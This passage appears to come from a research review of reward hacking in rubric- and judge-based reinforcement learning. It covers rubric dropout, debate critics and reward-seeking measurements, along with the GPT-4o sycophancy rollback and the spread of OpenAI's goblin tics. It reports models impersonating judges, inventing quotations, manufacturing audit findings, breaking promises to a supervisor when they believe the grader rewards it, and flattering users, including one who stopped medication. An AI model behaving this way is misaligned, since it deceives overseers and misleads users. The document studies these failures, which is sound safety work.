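| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, the best checkpoint from ordinary training scored higher than the late average with dropout, so stopping ordinary training at that checkpoint would have helped more. At step 600, with half the criteria dropped, the training judge still accepted 35% of the science criteria despite the reference judge rejecting them, compared with 43% without dropout.

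The smaller differences may be chance, because nearly every figure comes from one run. When the researchers repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, a gap larger than any gain from dropout in medicine. This variation also makes it hard to compare dropout fractions. For the 8B medical policy, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria gave scores between 28.5 and 30.1, and dropping 60% gave 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 without dropout. The researchers recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. The science gains of six to seven points for the 8B policy are better evidence that the method works.

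Dropping one criterion has little effect if another covers nearly the same thing. In one medical rubric about an elbow injury in children, three criteria concern the age after which the injury becomes rare. With $f=0.5$, independent dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes all three half the time. The researchers report that Block Dropout added 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six settings. But for the 4B medical policy, they compared the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier pair, independent dropout did better, by 26.2 to 25.1.

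POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0 against 28.2), possibly because those are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

By the end of ordinary training, the science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the maximum length. The study did not compare dropout with a length penalty, which might have prevented some of this.

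### Negative criteria and revised rubrics

A rubric can also subtract points for padding or self-praise. RIFL, a training method that *Rubric Dropout* cites, adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. It is hard to guess in advance which negative criteria a rubric will need, which may be why the ones in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, called pitfalls, made no difference.

The weight of a negative criterion matters less than how reliably the judge detects the fault. Suppose a rubric has positive weights that add up to 6 and a weight of −1 for self-praise, and the total is divided by 6 to give the score. If self-praise makes the judge 30 percentage points more likely to credit "has a suitable tone", which has a weight of 1, it raises the score by 0.05 on average. If the judge detects self-praise 80% of the time, the penalty lowers the score by 0.13 on average, so self-praise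 reduces the reward overall. If the judge detects a subtler form only 20% of the time, the average penalty is 0.03, so the subtler form raises the reward and training will reinforce it.

Developers can instead write negative criteria for faults that have already appeared. For example, every hundred training steps, a stronger model or a person could compare new answers with the starting policy's, without seeing the rubric, and describe what got worse. In the Scale AI study, such a comparison would have shown that the answers became less concise and less accurate even though their rubric scores rose.

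However, developers can revise the reward to fix a fault only after they find it. If a fault appears in 1% of answers, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. Each revision also changes what a given reward means, so developers need a fixed test to tell whether the policy is improving. The language model that writes the revisions may have the same preferences as the judge, such as a preference for extra headings, and it would then fail to correct them.

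### Leaving more of the checking to programs

Even when a rubric needs a judge, programs can check some of its criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model copies that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model is not shown the correct value, because it might copy that instead of the value in the answer. A judge scores the remaining criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. Programs could handle about 61% of the criteria in this judge's training data.

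To test the system, Yu and colleagues wrote 250 bad answers of each of four kinds and measured how often it gave them undeserved credit:

| Kind of answer | Program, correct value hidden | Program, correct value visible | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the system | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

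All three versions were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate on ordinary answers, so a test on those alone would have missed the difference. The improvement is modest because a language model still has to find the value. Answers written to fool the system got undeserved credit on 21.4% of the program-checked criteria and 13.7% of those left to the judge.

Training the language model to judge made a larger difference. Yu and colleagues had several leading models score sample answers, took the median score for each criterion, and used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for agreeing with it. The judge's accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, partly because it followed the required procedure more reliably.

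The whole system raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Rewarding only a correct final answer gave 76.4 to 77.4. This comparison shows that detailed rubrics help, but not how much the programs contributed. Programs would help less with a style rubric because, although they can count exclamation marks, they can't extract qualities like warmth from a reply.

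### Several judges, or a judge that keeps learning

Two judges may be harder for a policy to fool than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers, and an answer passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 4% of bad answers pass. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, about 13% pass. At 0.07, the correlation they found between leading models and small open-weight ones, about 5% pass. Choosing a judge of a different kind can therefore help more than choosing one from a different company.

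Requiring the judges to agree also rejects more good answers. Averaging their scores avoids this, but an answer that fools one judge out of three still gets a third of the undeserved credit. If nothing else in the group varies, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even that third into a full-sized advantage. Experiments with reward models suggest that combining judges helps only partly. *Rubric Dropout* cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

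Another option is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers, with labels from people or a stronger model. This keeps the judge's training data close to what the policy now writes, but the labels limit how accurate the new judge can be. In the Meta and Yale study, the reference judge rated useless answers highly, so retraining on its ratings would have trained the new judge to do the same.

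### Paying a critic to object

In training by debate, a second player argues against each answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where RLAIF means reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with rewards set by the votes of a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model being trained writes a solution and then, with different instructions, a critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If a share $r$ of the votes favours the solution, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$.

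Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Text impersonating the judge appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap.

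The steadier accuracy is more useful than the extra two points, since a team without correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked. But debate took more steps to reach that peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate by three-quarters to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured wordy arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic sometimes objected to trivial ambiguities in the question. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then raised accuracy nearly to that of the stronger judge without a reply.

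Other experiments give mixed support for debate. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy rose in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, but that the critic learned to win with false objections. They note that the model in that work had largely mastered its easier set of problems before training. In their own tests, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

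This method is harder to apply to conversation than to mathematics because a critique of style can't be checked against a correct answer. The critic's reward depends only on winning the judge's votes. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. A chat critic could usefully point out padding or flattery, but it could just as easily learn to call every warm reply flattering.

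In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it saw one at a time, because the judge's choice often depended on something other than correctness. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite when training a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With a reward for each separate report, the investigator learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Comparing two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. The tasks are too different to settle which method suits chat.

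Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing to find, so that raising an alarm was sometimes wrong. The chat equivalent would be prompts whose best answer is one plain sentence.

### Restraining the training algorithm

A KL penalty guards better against strange exploits than against gradual changes in style. In the plain KL-penalised problem, a kind of answer that starts with probability $p$ comes to make up half of all answers when its reward exceeds that of the others by

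$$\Delta=\beta\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $\beta=0.04$, a trick that starts in one answer out of 10,000 needs a reward advantage of 0.37 to reach half the answers. For headings that already appear in half the answers, an advantage of only 0.05 raises their share to 78%. GRPO rescales rewards, so its numbers differ, but it has the same difficulty limiting common features.

Experiments with the penalty have been disappointing. It did not prevent the decline in the Meta and Yale study. It restored the quality of Yoon and colleagues' smallest model, but removed nearly all the improvement in following constraints. The Olmo 3 team and Yu and colleagues trained without the penalty, but neither reports a matching run with it.

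Early stopping has better support, as the dropout results show. The 8B science policy reached its best score of 67.5 near step 200 and had fallen to about 46 by step 600. Finding that peak requires an outside judge, but only at checkpoints, so even an expensive judge is affordable. Yu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one with the best average on their 15 benchmarks. This is fair for comparing two methods, but it inflates both scores because they used the same benchmarks to choose the checkpoint and to calculate the final score.

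Stopping training also ends useful learning. A policy may still be getting better at explaining technical terms when its answers start to fill with compliments.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) present GRAFT, a method that confines updates from detected exploits to a separate set of parameters and deletes those parameters after training. Penalising detected exploits would instead push the policy towards exploits that the monitor misses. Deleting the parameters also removed some of these undetected exploits. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

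### Do more kinds of reward help?

Developers could also train on many tasks with different rewards, so that no single judge has too much influence. In its white paper on the Nemotron 3 models, NVIDIA (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and "less prone to reward hacking" than training on them in stages, as it had done before. The tasks included mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. NVIDIA publishes no comparison and doesn't explain how it measured hacking.

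Mixing chat prompts with other tasks plausibly makes the reward harder to exploit. Suppose a trick raises the reward by 0.3 on chat prompts, which are a fifth of the total, and lowers it by 0.1 on all others. A policy that used the trick everywhere would lose 0.02 on average, whereas in a chat-only stage it would gain 0.3. But a policy that learned to use the trick only on chat prompts would gain 0.06 on average across the mix. Mixing tasks therefore protects better against tricks used on every prompt than against tricks used only on certain kinds of prompt.

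A more worrying possibility is that varied training teaches the policy to work out what each grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as good behaviour earns the reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how training changes a model's traits. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

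An example with invented numbers shows how training in more environments can favor a general habit of guessing what the grader wants over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose each rewarded use of a strategy adds 0.01 to the logarithm of its odds, and training allows 2,000 such updates. A trick starts at odds of 1 to 100, and the general habit starts at 1 to 100,000. With one environment, both gain 20, so the trick stays ahead. With ten environments, each environment's trick gets only 200 updates and gains 2, while the general habit still gains 20 and overtakes them all.

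A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. There, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. The argument holds only if the tendency carries over from one environment to another and appears occasionally to begin with. In a toy experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that never appeared could not spread, even if it was correlated with the reward.

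Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in a real model. They took checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who want the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the measure as:

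$$\text{grader gap}=P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{grader wants it})-P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{developers want it})$$

In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap. The gap also tended to grow across 14 coding tests, while the model's preference between users, developers and a fictional law changed little.

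Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack rewards. As expected, the average gap on one coding habit was larger for this model (86 points) than for the unmodified one (33 points).

Reward-seeking grew during the o3 run, but it is unclear whether the variety of tasks caused this, since nobody repeated the run with fewer kinds of task. The effect may also not occur in every model. vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that in ordinary chat a model may rely on habits of pleasing users, and that it may reason about graders mainly in tasks that resemble its training.

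NVIDIA's result is compatible with the prediction about varied training. NVIDIA compared two ways of scheduling tasks and reported less hacking with one of them, while the prediction is about which general strategy grows as the number of environments increases. Mixing tasks could make narrow tricks such as padding earn less reward while increasing the reward for guessing what each grader favors. A policy that guessed well would show little hacking with good judges but a lot with weak ones. Højmark and colleagues point out that more variety cannot easily correct this, because a competent reward-seeker scores as well as a model that does what its developers intended. A direct test would train the same model with few and with many kinds of reward, using the same amount of compute, and measure both the rate of hacking and the grader gap.

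Some developers have since moved away from training on everything at once. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes recipes that train a separate specialist for each field and then teach a single final model to imitate them all. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra this way. Each specialist's training is less varied, which by the same reasoning should favour narrow tricks over reward-seeking, and the final model could pick up the tricks of every specialist it imitates.

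## What happened when style and user-feedback rewards reached ChatGPT?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, many of them on small models. OpenAI has also described two cases in which rewards gave ChatGPT habits the company didn't want. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, and from November 2025 several models mentioned goblins more and more often.

### The GPT-4o update

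In the year after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small changes to training separately, combined them and evaluated the resulting model. The changes in the April 2025 update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

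The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one example collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. On Sunday night OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

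Several tests before the launch had failed to stop the update. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although avoiding it is part of OpenAI's own specification for its models. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

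The A/B test was a poor check on this reward. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up would probably do well on the test even if its advice had got worse. Testing a policy with the same judge used to train it has the same weakness.

### What made GPT-4o more sycophantic?

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People can rate an answer before acting on its advice, so a thumbs-up may only mean that the answer was pleasant to read. The longer account of 2 May adds that the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

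Changes that are harmless separately can do this in combination. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.10. A feedback reward that favours the flattering answer by 0.06 doesn't reverse the order, and neither does another change of the same size. Together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.)

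There is little doubt that the update included the new thumbs reward and made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The link between the two is OpenAI's inference, which it calls an "early assessment", and it writes only that each change "may have played a part". A convincing test would repeat the training with only the thumbs reward removed, but OpenAI has not published one.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the prompt, aiming to reduce much of the harm quickly. Even if the change worked, it would not show whether the original prompt or the training caused the problem, because new instructions can also suppress behavior learned in training.

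#### Does human feedback favour agreement?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users prefer agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three public sets of human choices between answers. Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from ordinary users, is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's ratings. There, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. The gap of 8.6 percentage points is small, and some of it comes from cases where the user was right and the answer should have agreed.

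Across the three sets, the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was correct. Chatbot Arena was an exception, with a gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The gap for such claims was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, which records crowdworkers' choices, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The effect of a feedback reward therefore depends a good deal on who gives the feedback and what they are asked. The study did not train a model on any of these votes.

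A slight preference on average can still become a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much the ideal policy under a KL penalty changes. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false belief, the change in that share is

$$p'-p=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},\qquad m_a=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid a\big]$$

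Here $a$ is 1 for answers that agree and 0 for answers that don't. Whether training makes agreement more or less common depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward if the KL penalty is strong, but a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result if the penalty is weak.

Suppose every answer that corrects the user earns a reward of 0.5, while 95% of answers that agree with the user earn 0.4 and the other 5% earn 1.0. Corrections then earn more on average, 0.5 against 0.43. If half of the starting model's answers agree, the share that agree after training falls slightly to 49% with $\beta=1$ but rises to 89% with $\beta=0.1$. A reward that looks harmless in a trial with a high $\beta$ could thus increase sycophancy when a lower $\beta$ allows stronger optimization. It is unknown whether anything like this happened with GPT-4o.

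Sycophancy could also come from a judge's rubric. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

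After 1,000 steps, models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The difference was only 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is modest, the values were chosen deliberately, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. Still, a judge with a well-meant rubric can push a model toward inappropriate agreement, as rewards based on users' thumbs-up ratings can.

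Memory may have mattered more than OpenAI thought. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7.0 points on average and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The users were synthetic and the study did not test the April update, so memory is only a plausible contributor.

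#### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to offer some users an early test version, and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

Withdrawing the update did not change what users liked. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it lacked the older model's personality. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, and in October it announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o. Some of those users may have valued a warm tone rather than agreement with false beliefs, but a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between the two.

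### The goblins

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also promised a choice of personalities, so that one default style did not have to suit 500 million weekly users. It later offered one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who undercuts pretension through language. During reinforcement learning, a separate reward encouraged answers in this style.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word "goblin". Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been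 rare. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cautions that frequency alone doesn't make a word a tic, because some subjects call for repetition.

With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger and easier to trace. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

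The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, which could explain part of this difference, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is good evidence that training reinforced the words. The reward may have favoured these answers because they were more playful in other ways, but training would still have made the words more common.

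Ordinary tests had missed the habit because no evaluation score fell and no training metric jumped. Mentioning a goblin can be charming in one answer, but it became a problem when repeated across thousands, and a reward that scores each answer separately can't detect that repetition.

### From one personality to all of them

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions during training. For example, if they doubled from 2% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they might have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% without it. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. But another cause that affected both conditions could produce the same pattern, and only a training run without the Nerdy reward would rule that out.

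OpenAI also describes a loop that could carry the habit into later models. The reward makes goblins more common in the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers then reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. The next model starts out more likely to write about goblins, and some of its answers may become examples in turn. Imitation then preserves the habit even without the reward.

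OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. The investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

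As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

The examples in the data make the loop plausible, but OpenAI has not reported training the same model with and without them. OpenAI also doesn't say in its account whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward. If so, the habit could have come from that reward, the reused answers or both.

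#### An outside test

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the question with small open-weight models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned the models on answers that mentioned goblins, each time under one fixed system prompt, and then tested them under other prompts. When they trained with the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly didn't spread to other prompts. The rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others.

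The result changed when the model had already learned the habit without any system prompt. These are the shares of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three system prompts used in the second stage:

| Training on goblin answers | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a specific system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
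| Without a system prompt, then under a specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a fresh model under a specific prompt had almost no effect under other prompts, but in a model that already mentioned goblins by default, the same training raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts by more than 20 points. This suggests that OpenAI's two explanations could reinforce each other, because once reused answers had made goblins part of the default style, the effects of further Nerdy training would have spread much more easily. However, Zhao and colleagues trained the models in the goblin experiments by imitation, so they did not test a style reward.

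They also tested whether a KL penalty, applied only on prompts without a system message, could confine a habit to the prompt it was trained under. After Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. With the penalty, that rate fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer could try this when training a personality, but it would not help if answers from that personality later entered the general training data.

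### Would anyone notice a less obvious habit?

*the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay written the week after OpenAI's account, argues that the company found the problem only because the habit involved a single noun that it could search for. A reward could also spread a preference for certain formatting, or change how confident a model sounds, and a word search would find neither. The essay concludes that rewards probably spread beyond their intended conditions much more often than anyone reports. That seems likely, but one conspicuous case can't show how often it happens.

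*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a less visible example. A model was learning to write software tools, and early in training, tools with several helper functions tended to score well. By the sixth step, the model was writing elaborate helpers even in tools that broke because their main function no longer had the required name. A separate count of mismatched names revealed the cause, which the total reward did not show.

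### Grok 4.1

In November 2025, xAI released a model trained specifically for style and personality. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), it used reinforcement learning to improve these qualities along with helpfulness and alignment, and advanced reasoning models supplied the rewards. During a two-week trial on live traffic, people who didn't know which model had written each answer preferred the new model's answers 64.78% of the time.

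xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a less welcome change. One test asks a factual question and adds a wrong answer that the user thinks may be right. Grok 4 gave in to the suggestion at a rate of 0.07. For Grok 4.1, the rate was 0.19 when it reasoned first and 0.23 when it answered directly. On a test of lying under pressure, the rate rose from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46.

As with GPT-4o, users preferred a model that was more sycophantic than its predecessor. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had measured sycophancy before it published the model's results, and it released the model anyway. xAI writes that training against sycophancy reduced it, but doesn't explain why the rate was still about three times that of Grok 4. The style rewards are an obvious possible cause, but the two models may differ in many other ways, and xAI has not published a comparison that isolates those rewards.
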